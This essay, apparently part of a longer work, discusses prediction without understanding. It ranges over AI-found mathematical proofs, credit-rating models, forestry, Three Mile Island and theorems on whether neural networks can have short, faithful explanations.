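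Some of the difficulty comes from bad writing, which people can fix. Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had found in late September. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that they posted their paper four hours after OpenAI's version appeared, and that Kogler considers theirs much better. But ten days for one proof is a long time when there are 722 manuscripts, and Kogler presumably chose a proof he expected to be able to follow.

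Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that research on how programmers understand code will help with proofs, because a Lean proof is also a program. For his doctorate in the 1980s, he analysed what programmers said aloud as they worked on software. If readers of proofs, like chess masters, recognise familiar patterns instead of holding every step in memory, a proof that uses unfamiliar patterns will be hard to follow even if each step is simple.

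A more extreme case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 97 years. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

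Tymoczko's objection applies more strongly here than to the four-colour proof, whose strategy people devised. The replies to him still hold, and there are good grounds for believing the theorem. Mathematicians lack an explanation that would let them say which assumptions the proof needs and whether its methods would work on a related problem. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London sees the result as largely a triumph of human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created, but she says the role of mathematics was never just to prove results. In his blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit similarly describes solving well-known problems as a proxy for new understanding. It was a good proxy for a long time because people could rarely solve such a problem without learning something that others could use.

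### Krakauer's schism

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, thinks this separation is spreading through science. *At the limits of thought* (Krakauer, 2020) is about systems that learn and evolve, such as cells, brains and markets. New algorithms can forecast some features of their behaviour, but people can't see how the algorithms do it. According to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute, he holds that scientific instruments and mathematical models once deepened people's understanding, and that understanding and prediction have split only in recent years.

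The chess and mathematics cases support his main point that people can have perfect predictions, or near certainty, without being able to explain them. But this is not new. The St Albans tide table came more than 400 years before Newton explained the tides, and Carter notes that millions of people have taken metformin, a diabetes drug, over about 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works.

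Prediction without understanding can also occur in systems that don't learn or evolve. The rules of chess fit on a page, and engineers designed and understand the 6502 processor. In these cases, the gap came from how people got their answers. A tablebase works through every position, and Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor, but neither procedure requires finding the ideas that would make the answers understandable.

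People can also understand a system well without being able to forecast it far ahead from a measured starting value, as with the logistic map. Weather forecasting is closer to Krakauer's own examples. How neural networks reach their forecasts is hard to follow, but meteorologists still understand a great deal about why storms form.

Krakauer's thesis could also mean that some systems can be predicted but will never have an explanation that a person can understand. None of these cases shows that such systems exist. People already had an explanation of the 6502, four grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero, and mathematicians have had only weeks to study the new proofs. The longest chess endings are the best candidates, but the only evidence is that nobody has found a principle behind them so far.

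## How simplified models mislead the people who use them

Most of the models people rely on are sometimes wrong, unlike a chess tablebase, which is never wrong about a position it covers. A model that has worked well for years can fail because a variable it omits becomes important, or because the system moves outside the range in which the model was accurate. People can also reshape a system to match their model of it, and lose things that the model omitted.

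### The missing .forward file

The programmer Joel Spolsky proposes in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction leaks when the details it was supposed to hide affect the user anyway.

One of his examples is a mail system that lost messages. Users could forward their mail by putting another address in a file called .forward in their home directory. The home directories were on a separate file server, but a network file system let the mail program open them as if they were on its own disk. When the server went down, the mail program couldn't find the .forward files, so it didn't forward incoming mail, and a few messages disappeared.

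On a local disk, a missing .forward file means that the user hasn't asked for forwarding, but on a remote disk it can also mean that the server is down. The mail program treated these two cases the same although they called for different actions, which caused no problems until the server went down. If the file system had distinguished an unreachable server from a missing file, the mail program could have held the messages and tried again later.

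*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a blog post from the same week, objects that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and so can't fail. Either the software doesn't meet the specification, or the programmer chose the wrong one. This is a sensible way to work out what needs fixing. In the mail example, treating a remote file as a local one requires something that no network can always deliver. But the distinction doesn't help users notice the problem, because everything looks normal until their mail goes missing.

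### A 1 in 250,000 chance of default

A credit rating summarises the risk of a loan in a few letters. In *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, Gordy and Willemann (2010) studied how the rating agencies' models had handled the CPDO, an unusually complicated investment, just before the financial crisis.

Investors in a CPDO lend money to a fund, which keeps it in cash and earns extra income by insuring other investors against defaults by large companies. The first CPDO could insure up to 15 times as much debt as it had in cash. The yearly price of this insurance, called the spread, rises when investors expect more defaults. The fund then loses money because it has already sold insurance at a lower price. If the spread rises by half a percentage point, a five-year contract loses about 2.2% of the amount insured, so a fund that has insured 15 times its cash loses about a third of its money.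 Its rules then require it to insure more, up to its limit, to win the money back. This strategy works if spreads fall again after a rise, as they usually had.

In March 2007, the rating agency Moody's gave its highest rating, Aaa, to a CPDO arranged by the bank UBS. Gordy and Willemann explain that this rating required the model's probability of default within a year to be less than 1 in 250,000. The CPDO defaulted eight months later. CPDOs usually default when the fund's value falls to 10% of the original investment, so if this one had the usual terms, investors lost at least 90% of their money.

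This CPDO insured only financial companies, which were hit early in the crisis. Gordy and Willemann also calculated what would have happened to a fund that closely imitated the first CPDO, which insured a broader group of companies. The table compares the imitation's value with the rating Standard & Poor's gave the first CPDO.

| Date | Value of the imitation fund (99 at the start) | Rating of the real CPDO |
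|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2007 | 107.5 | AAA |
| 14 March 2008 | 14 | BBB− |
| 2 May 2008 | 82.9 | BBB− |
| 20 November 2008 | 10 (default) | Withdrawn in October |

Banks sold most CPDOs in late 2006 and early 2007, after nearly three calm years in which spreads had fallen to about 0.35 percentage points in North America. The spread reached 0.85 points in late November 2007 and 1.93 in March 2008. Gordy and Willemann accept that it is debatable whether a model built in 2006 should have allowed for the conditions of 2008. They are more critical about late 2007, because spreads had been at similar levels in 2002, yet such levels were very unlikely under both agencies' models.

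In August 2007, after a Goldman Sachs fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year, the bank's finance chief, David Viniar, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that if losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a loss of five standard deviations should occur on one trading day in about 14,000 years, and a loss of 25 on one day in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. They found incompetence a more believable explanation than bad luck.

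A distribution with more frequent extremes can make a practical difference, contrary to another claim by Dowd and colleagues. A loss of 25 standard deviations occurs about once in 300 years under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed curve that economists sometimes use for daily returns. The enormous number therefore comes mostly from the curve's assumed shape in a region with hardly any data to check it. Several such days in a row would still be extraordinary unless bad days tend to cluster, as they do in real markets.

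More data doesn't always help. *WARNING* (2010) discusses a stock-trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days in August 2007, a loss with a one-in-800-billion chance under a normal distribution. It argues that a longer history would have revealed little about this loss because markets and the economy keep changing. That may be true of the trading strategy, but it does little to excuse the CPDO models, since spreads had reached similar levels only five years earlier.

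### Planting forests to match the tables

Eighteenth-century German officials wanted to know how much wood their forests could supply each year without running out. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes Johann Gottlieb Beckmann's method. Assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the right colour, then used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Foresters used such counts to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

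The estimates covered wood that the state could sell. They left out the fodder, fruit, medicinal plants and grazing that villagers got from the forest, and the soil, insects and fungi that affected how the trees grew. These omissions did little harm while foresters were only estimating revenue. But foresters then began to make the forests easier to count and manage, clearing the undergrowth and replacing mixed woodland with rows of trees of the same age and species, often Norway spruce.

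Villagers lost many of the products that nobody had counted. The first generation of spruce grew very well, which Scott attributes partly to soil that the old forest had built up. Spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so problems with the second generation took roughly a century to become clear. Scott quotes a German forester, Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce.

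Forestry researchers have found less evidence of decline than this suggests. Evans writes in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* that a 1923 report described large areas of second- and third-generation spruce growing poorly in Saxony, but that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. A later review from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, adds that subsequent investigations did not confirm an extensive problem, and that European forests generally grow faster now than they did 50 years earlier.

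But faster growth doesn't show that the monocultures were harmless. In *Changes of Tree and Stand Growth*, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues attribute the long-term changes to climate change and substances deposited from the air, rather than to forest management. Faster growth from these causes could hide a loss of soil fertility.

Evans's comparisons from other countries are more informative, because foresters measured several generations of trees on the same land.

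| Plantation | Change in growth | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pine in South Australia | Second generation about 30% lower | Loss of organic matter, and weeds |
| Chinese fir in China | Second generation about 10% lower, third up to 40% lower again | Removal of whole trees and organic matter, and invading grass and bamboo |
| Pine in Swaziland, on the main soil types | Third generation about 6% higher than the second | No decline to explain |

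All of these were monocultures, so planting a single species doesn't by itself make later generations fail. The results depended on soil and on how foresters treated the site, which a count of trees leaves out.

Historians have also corrected the impression that a central state imposed a single theory. *The Magic Of One* (2011) argues that there was never a scientific theory of monoculture, only a practice that created problems for scientists to solve. Some German foresters were warning about disease and impoverished soil by the 1880s. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, point out that German forests were under central administration only in the Nazi period and in East Germany. These corrections weaken the story that counting trees ruined Germany's forests, but not Scott's point about the villagers, whose losses didn't depend on how well the spruce grew.

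### The illusion of explanatory depth

People could guard against gaps in their models if they knew where the gaps were, but they tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth.

In their first experiment, graduate students learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 by studying examples of shallow, partial and thorough understanding of a crossbow. They then rated their understanding of a long list of devices. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of them worked, such as a zip or a cylinder lock, and rated themselves again. They rated themselves once more after answering a question that required real knowledge, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Their average rating fell from roughly 4 to roughly 3. After reading an expert's explanation,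 the students rated their new understanding much higher, so the exercise hadn't simply worn down their confidence.

The drop was much smaller or absent when Rozenblit and Keil asked about film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits. The illusion was stronger for devices with many visible parts, and the researchers suggested that people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work together.

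In 2006 Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist in Liverpool, found similar gaps in people's understanding of bicycles. Many adults drew or chose designs that could not work, including some with the chain around both wheels, which would stop the front wheel from steering.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended the method to politics in 2013. After people tried to explain how a policy would work, they rated their understanding lower and became more moderate in their views. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to reproduce these results in 2021 with three larger, preregistered studies. Participants again rated their understanding lower, but their views did not become more moderate. Trying to explain something therefore seems to reliably show people that they don't understand it, but it doesn't necessarily change their minds.

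### Three Mile Island

The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misunderstood their reactor for more than two hours on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the plant was sending power to open the valve. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

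The operators also relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, because no instrument showed the level in the reactor itself. In normal operation, a high level in the tank meant that the whole system had plenty of water. With the valve at the top of the tank stuck open, the tank filled while the reactor lost water. The operators had learned not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

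In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that accidents like this are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't make sense of at the time. Tight coupling means that each failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely harms another. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and as Perrow describes it, it is nearly the opposite of a near-decomposable system. Adding safety devices may not help, because they create more interactions.

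Perrow also argued that such systems need to be managed in two contradictory ways, and that no organisation can do both. People on the spot need to use their own judgement when failures combine unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central instructions immediately.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley thought they had found organisations that could run hazardous systems safely. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which had very few serious accidents for such dangerous work. Officers on the carriers normally followed a strict hierarchy, but during intense flight operations, authority passed to whoever had the relevant expertise. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. When one sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine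 could suck it in, the carrier sent its aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched. The sailor later received a commendation. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed this work into high-reliability theory, list a reluctance to simplify among the habits of such organisations.

Three Mile Island itself is evidence for the high-reliability side. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned his colleagues about this, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that the accident was therefore a fairly ordinary, preventable failure of management.

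Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the American nuclear arsenal, which had a good safety record and many of the features that high-reliability researchers recommend. He found a series of dangerous near misses, some caused by safety measures, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than theirs.

A good record is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. A plant with a 1 in 50 chance of a serious accident each year has a better than one-in-three chance of going 50 years without one. Tests for rare failures of AI systems have a similar problem. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute because he didn't specify how soon an accident should happen. The Berkeley studies show that organisations can manage some complex, tightly coupled work well, but not that they can reduce the risk to zero. Even a small risk matters a great deal when a system's worst accident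 would be intolerable, and Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

### Working with imperfect models

People can reduce these risks by stating the conditions under which a model should hold. Thompson's evolved circuit was reliable only within a 10-degree temperature range, and anyone who knew this could check a thermometer before trusting it. A CPDO's rating came with no such conditions. If it had included the highest spread at which the notes could keep their rating, investors could have compared it with spreads in 2002.

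A range of validity is only useful if people notice when the system leaves it, so they also need to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Small errors in the same direction can reveal a missing variable long before a disaster does. In South Australia, foresters had measured the fall in growth by the early 1960s. Experiments then showed that keeping organic matter on the site and controlling weeds largely prevented it, and by 1990 the decline had stopped. The Australian reports prompted foresters in Swaziland to start measuring in 1968. They found a decline between the first two generations on 13% of the forest, where the soil was poor in phosphate, and began adding phosphate. Evans worries that shrinking research budgets will make such long records harder to keep.

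Several models are usually better than one. In the M4 forecasting competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series of economic and other data, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined several forecasts. But this works well only if the models make different mistakes. If *k* models each have an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of

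σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

Averaging ten uncorrelated models cuts the variance by 90%, but only by 18% if their correlation is 0.8. An investor who compared the models of Moody's and Standard & Poor's would have gained little, because both treated high spreads as very unlikely. Varying a model's assumptions can reveal more. Gordy and Willemann cite work by Cont and Jessen, who found that small changes in certain assumptions about spreads could greatly change the rating that their own model gave a CPDO.

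People also need a way to look beneath the summary when it stops making sense. Spolsky writes that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", because programmers can't fix a leak without knowing what the abstraction was hiding. Nobody can learn every level of a modern computer, though. *Leaky abstractions and hockey stick learning curves* (2009) suggests learning lower levels only until the abstractions no longer leak. How many levels that takes depends on the work, and a programmer may find out only when something breaks.

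At Three Mile Island, temperature readings from the pipe beyond the relief valve suggested a leak from early on, but the operators explained them away. A supervisor who arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve was open and had someone close a backup valve. This stopped the leak, which had lasted about two hours and twenty minutes. American regulators later required nuclear plants to show operators the actual position of their relief valves.

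## Whether a capable AI can have a short and faithful explanation

After Three Mile Island, regulators could ask for a better valve indicator because engineers knew how the reactor worked. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a large neural network works. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and no engineer chooses them one by one. Some researchers argue that an explanation of such a system can't be both faithful and short enough for a person to use.

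### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make this argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They are criticising mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by identifying the internal parts and computations behind its behaviour. They cite a decade of disappointing experiments, but they also argue from size, roughly as follows:

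1. An advanced model's capabilities lie in its weights, which fill terabytes.
2. People can work only with a short explanation, of about a paragraph or less than a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller, and would not have needed such a complex system.
4. They do need it, because much of the complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right.
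5. A short explanation therefore leaves out these edge cases, which are often where the danger lies.

In support, they quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, researchers would have solved the problem long ago. They also suggest that a frontier model may be no easier to explain than a driver's choice of one parking space over the next, which the driver often can't explain. This comparison is weak because researchers can read and change every weight in a model, while a driver can't inspect their own neurons.

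The size of the weights file is only an upper limit on the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Training starts from random numbers, and some of that randomness can remain in the weights without affecting what the model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that models often keep most of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the weights contain a lot of redundancy. But a terabyte is a billion times as long as a kilobyte, so shrinking a terabyte model to a thousandth of its size would still leave a gigabyte to explain.

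The claim that a short description would make the large model unnecessary is more doubtful. The chess tablebase for positions with up to seven pieces fills more than 16 terabytes in a widely used compressed format, but the procedure for building it fits in a paragraph. Together with the rules of chess, that procedure determines every entry. The table is still worth storing, because without it a computer might have to repeat an enormous calculation to evaluate one position. So a paragraph can describe a system exactly without replacing it. Such a description may do little to help people understand a model, however, just as the paragraph about the tablebase doesn't help a player find the winning move.

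Whoever writes a summary can choose to describe the exceptions that might cause harm and leave out thousands that wouldn't. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. That risk is a good reason to list the important exceptions separately, but it doesn't show that the list would be too long.

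### The complexity gap theorem

Rao tries to formalize the intuition about size. He treats an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function, *g*, which approximates *f* and is simple enough for a person to understand. He measures its simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*g*). His complexity gap theorem states that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *f* and *g* differ on at least one input.

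The theorem does little more than restate the definition of *K*(*f*) as the length of the shortest program that computes *f*. If *f* and *g* agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, and *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*).

The theorem also doesn't measure how much the difference matters. Suppose a program reads messages of 1,000 bits and answers "no" to all of them except a password chosen by 1,000 coin tosses. The program's complexity is about 1,000 bits, because any version of it has to contain the password. The explanation "it always answers no" is much simpler, so it must be wrong somewhere, and it is wrong on exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. For most purposes this is an excellent explanation, but if a "yes" opens a bank vault, a security officer needs to know that a password exists, and the explanation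 leaves that out.

Rao adds a minimum size for the largest error, but that minimum is just the smallest possible difference between one of the system's outputs and any other output. For a yes-or-no system, this means the explanation is wrong at least once. For a system that outputs a number, the minimum may be a difference in the last decimal place.

This is a problem for his main conclusion about regulation, that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. His proof assumes that the minimum error stops being negligible once a system is complex enough, but his formula doesn't imply that this error grows with complexity. For example, a longer password makes the program more complex, but the short explanation is wrong on an even smaller share of messages.

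For some functions, every short explanation is badly wrong. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose a yes-or-no answer for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs of 20 bits. Rao's calculation shows that every explanation up to about 18% as long as the full list of answers, or 189,000 bits, will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao overstates this result by applying it to every explanation even slightly shorter than the list. An explanation that lists the first 60% of the answers and says "no" to the rest is wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. For a one-kilobyte explanation, the same method gives an error rate of at least 44%, which is hardly better than guessing.

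But a trained network is very different from a random function, which has no patterns to learn. The network is useful because its answers to new inputs follow patterns in its training data. The result could still apply to parts of its behaviour that consist of arbitrary facts.

### Inputs that never occur

People usually care most about the inputs a system will actually receive, so Rao also considers average error, which weights each input by how often it occurs. He claims that any explanation simpler than the system still has an average error above zero. The password program is a counterexample. If nobody ever sends the password, the explanation "it always answers no" has an average error of zero, although it is far simpler than the program.

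The proof mishandles inputs that never occur. Rao replaces *f* with a simpler function that gives the same outputs on the inputs that do occur and something simple on the rest. He argues that a program for this function, plus the corrections needed to recover *f*, would be shorter than the shortest program for *f*, which is impossible. This works only if the corrections take fewer bits than the simplification saved. For the password program, the correction is the password, which takes as many bits as the simplification saved.

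So the proof doesn't establish anything about inputs that never occur, and a short explanation can be perfect on all the others. How reassuring this is depends on where the inputs come from. A thermostat will probably keep receiving the same temperatures as before, but an attacker will look for inputs that a chatbot has never received.

Another of Rao's results suggests how much restricting the range of inputs could help. He considers functions whose output can't change faster than a certain rate, and approximates them by dividing the range of inputs into small cells with one output each. With ten divisions per dimension, this takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells for inputs with 1,000 dimensions. Real data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, and if that surface has ten, about 10¹⁰ cells are enough. Even that is too many for a person to read, but these figures are upper limits, and some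 functions have much shorter explanations. For example, a function that adds up 1,000 numbers can be explained in one line.

Explaining a single decision can be much easier. Suppose a credit model's score changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in an applicant's data, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Then "the score is about 0.7" is accurate enough for every applicant whose data is within 0.05 units of the data of someone who scored 0.7. Rao claims that explanations stay almost this short for much larger groups of similar inputs. His proof works only for small groups, because it doesn't count the extra length needed to specify a different score for each part of a larger group.

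### The Suzuki–Wang inequality

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more informative result that also accounts for the AI's performance. They allow its outputs to be random, as a chatbot's usually are. Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the AI gives output *y* given input *x*. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate these probabilities to any precision.

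Suppose that *e* is a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with input *x*, and that it has |*e*| characters of *L* bits each. Then, for every output *y*,

−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log₂(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + *c*.

*C*(*y* | *x*) is a slight variant of conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The constant *c* is the same for every AI, input and output. The term −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) is called the log-perplexity. If *y* is the correct output, a good AI gives it a high probability, so the log-perplexity is low.

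The reasoning is similar to the two-part description of Dennett's dots. Someone who has the input and the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities. A standard coding method then assigns short codes to likely outputs, so that *y* gets a code of about −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce *y*, so their total length can't be much less than *C*(*y* | *x*). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

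For example, suppose the correct output has a complexity of 8,000 bits and the AI's log-perplexity is 3,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation and the logarithmic term must make up the other 5,000 bits. The logarithmic term is about 25 bits, so the explanation must supply about 4,975 bits. At seven bits per character, that is about 711 characters, or around 120 words.

This minimum doesn't prevent human understanding, since it is about the length of the paragraph that Hendrycks and Hiscott think people can work with. For ordinary outputs, it can't be much longer than that. A program can always produce *y* by printing it, so *C*(*y* | *x*), and therefore the explanation length that the inequality requires, is never much more than the length of *y*. If a model only approves or refuses loans, each output is a single bit, so the inequality places no useful limit on how short an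 explanation of a decision can be.

A complete account of an AI has to cover every input, so, as Suzuki and Wang point out, it must be at least as long as the explanation for any one input, apart from a constant. We can get a much higher minimum by treating many questions as one long input. Suppose an AI knows the birthplaces of a million people, each answer takes 20 bits, and the questions give no clues. The list of answers then has a complexity of about 20 million bits. If the AI gives each correct answer a probability of one half, its total log-perplexity is a million bits. A completely faithful account of the AI then needs about 19 million bits, or 2.7 million characters, because it has to contain the facts the AI has memorised.

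Noise has the opposite effect. The next 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even a perfect forecaster can only give each toss a probability of one half. The log-perplexity is therefore also 1,000 bits, so the explanation doesn't need to contain any of them. The table compares this with two cases of memorised information, again ignoring the constant.

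| What the AI has to produce | Complexity of the correct output | AI's log-perplexity | Minimum length of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next 1,000 tosses of a fair coin | About 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | None |
| A random 1,000-bit key that it has memorised | About 1,000 bits | 0 | About 140 characters |
| A million memorised birthplaces | About 20 million bits | 1 million bits | About 2.7 million characters |

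Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this difficulty. The entropy of an output is the lowest average log-perplexity that any forecaster, including an AI, can achieve. If entropy replaced complexity in their inequality, an empty explanation would satisfy it. They reply that complexity can be far greater than entropy, and prove it with a case like the memorised key, where the correct output is always the same long random string.

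The inequality is therefore useful only to the extent that the correct output depends on things an AI can know. The AI in the 8,000-bit example can average a log-perplexity of 3,000 bits only if chance accounts for no more than about 3,000 bits of the output. A request for a poem has many good answers, so most of a poem's complexity comes from arbitrary choices. Even an excellent model will have a high log-perplexity, so the inequality will give only a small minimum length for the explanation.

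### What the papers recommend to regulators

Rao advises regulators not to demand full explainability. He thinks a rule should state how complex an explanation may be and how large its error may be, with stricter error limits for riskier uses. The rule should also depend on the explanation's purpose, since an auditor and a person affected by a decision need different explanations. Before adopting a rule, regulators should assess whether anyone can comply with it. For the riskiest uses, they might limit the complexity of the AI itself.

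These are mostly sensible suggestions, and they don't need the theorems to support them. The feasibility assessment is harder than Rao implies, because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A company can show that a requirement is feasible by producing an explanation that meets it. But it will rarely be able to prove that no such explanation exists, for the same reason that nobody can prove a large file incompressible. Rao suggests practical substitutes for some kinds of model, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree, but these measure the explanations that people already have.

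He also suggests that the transparency requirement in Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act may contradict itself, but his theorem doesn't show that it does. As he describes it, the article requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output while remaining accurate. The theorem rules out a simpler program that gives exactly the same outputs, but people can interpret an output without such a program.

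Suzuki and Wang recommend that governments and companies assume explanations of AI will always be incomplete. Researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. In exceptional cases where lower performance is acceptable, a company could use a simpler model and explain it completely.

Suzuki and Wang's theorem is a good reason not to require complete faithfulness from an AI that knows a great deal. But it doesn't establish how incomplete an explanation has to be, a question they leave to future work. The inequality is compatible with an explanation that is right in 99.9% of cases and with one that is right in 60%, so a company can't use it to excuse a poor explanation.

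### Is length a good measure of difficulty?

Suzuki and Wang measure an explanation by its length because they consider shortness necessary for understanding, though not sufficient. People read English at about 238 words a minute, so someone who never stopped would read about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model with 7 billion weights is 28 billion bits long even at four bits per weight, so reading it would take seven years. Reading a terabyte would take 2,000 years. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or only about 233,000 bits.

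These figures show that nobody can read through a large model's weights. But people regularly use texts that are too long to read through or memorise. The last printed edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had about 40 million words. Reading all of it at the same speed would take almost a year of eight-hour days, but someone who wants to know about Iceland can find the article in a minute, because most articles make sense on their own and are in alphabetical order. The account of the AI that knows a million birthplaces could likewise be a long alphabetical list, which would be completely faithful and which anyone could use.

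Suzuki and Wang point out that a long but regular explanation, such as 01 repeated a million times, has a short version. An encyclopedia has no comparably short version, but people can use it because it divides into parts they can consult separately, much like Simon's nearly decomposable systems. A list of weights is unusable because each weight's effect depends on a great many others.

A description can also be short but very hard to use. AlphaZero taught itself chess from just the rules and random weights. Its network has more than 20 million weights, which take up roughly 700 million bits at 32 bits each. Suppose the training program and all the software it depends on take up a megabyte, or 8 million bits. Anyone with this program and the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices, can in principle recreate every weight. They would also have to fix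 the order in which thousands of processors do their work. The complexity of the weights is then little more than 1% of their length.

Rao equates the complexity of a function with the least mental resources needed to understand it. On that measure, the training program and seed are a perfect and comparatively simple explanation of AlphaZero. But a chess player who studied the program would not learn why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. They would have to repeat the training, which took 44 million games, and would then have the same weights, which they still could not explain. The program is short but takes a very long time to run, as with Bennett's logically deep strings. Schut and her colleagues had to study the trained network itself to get even a few ideas out of AlphaZero.

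### Explaining a network by how it learned

Some researchers think that people should look for explanations of a neural network in the program that trains it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. They propose explaining networks by their architecture (how the units connect), objective (what training rewards) and learning rule (how the weights change). They conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn may likewise be much easier to understand than the connections that result.

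This kind of explanation answers some useful questions. AlphaZero's objective rewards winning but gives nothing extra for winning quickly or with more pieces left. Without running AlphaZero, someone who knows this can see why it might give up a piece to make a win safer, and can predict that a different reward would change its style.

A description of how a network was trained is the same for every network trained that way. Yet two networks with the same architecture, objective and learning rule but different random seeds may choose different moves in some positions or make different rare mistakes. The description can help a safety inspector decide what to look for, but it usually can't settle whether one particular network has a dangerous flaw. Adding the seed determines the answer in principle, but nobody can work it out by looking at the seed.

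Unlike AlphaZero, language models also learn from text that people wrote, so an exact description of their training has to include that text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which take up tens of terabytes. The 405 billion weights of the largest version take up about 800 gigabytes, so the description is much longer than the model. It may still be easier to use than the weights, because people can search the text for a name or a phrase.

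### Answering one question faithfully

People who oversee an AI often need a faithful answer to one question rather than an explanation of the whole system. Suppose a large neural network recommends insulin doses, and a simple final step reduces any dose above ten units to ten. The statement "it never recommends more than ten units" is then true for every input, however complex the network is.

None of the theorems rules out such a statement. It doesn't count as an explanation under Rao's definition, because nobody could use it to reproduce the doses. Suzuki and Wang's inequality applies if we define the output as whether a dose is above ten units, but the correct output is then always the same, so its complexity and the required length are both close to zero. The size argument fails for the same reason. A summary of all the doses would have to leave out some edge cases, but a statement about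 one property can cover every case.

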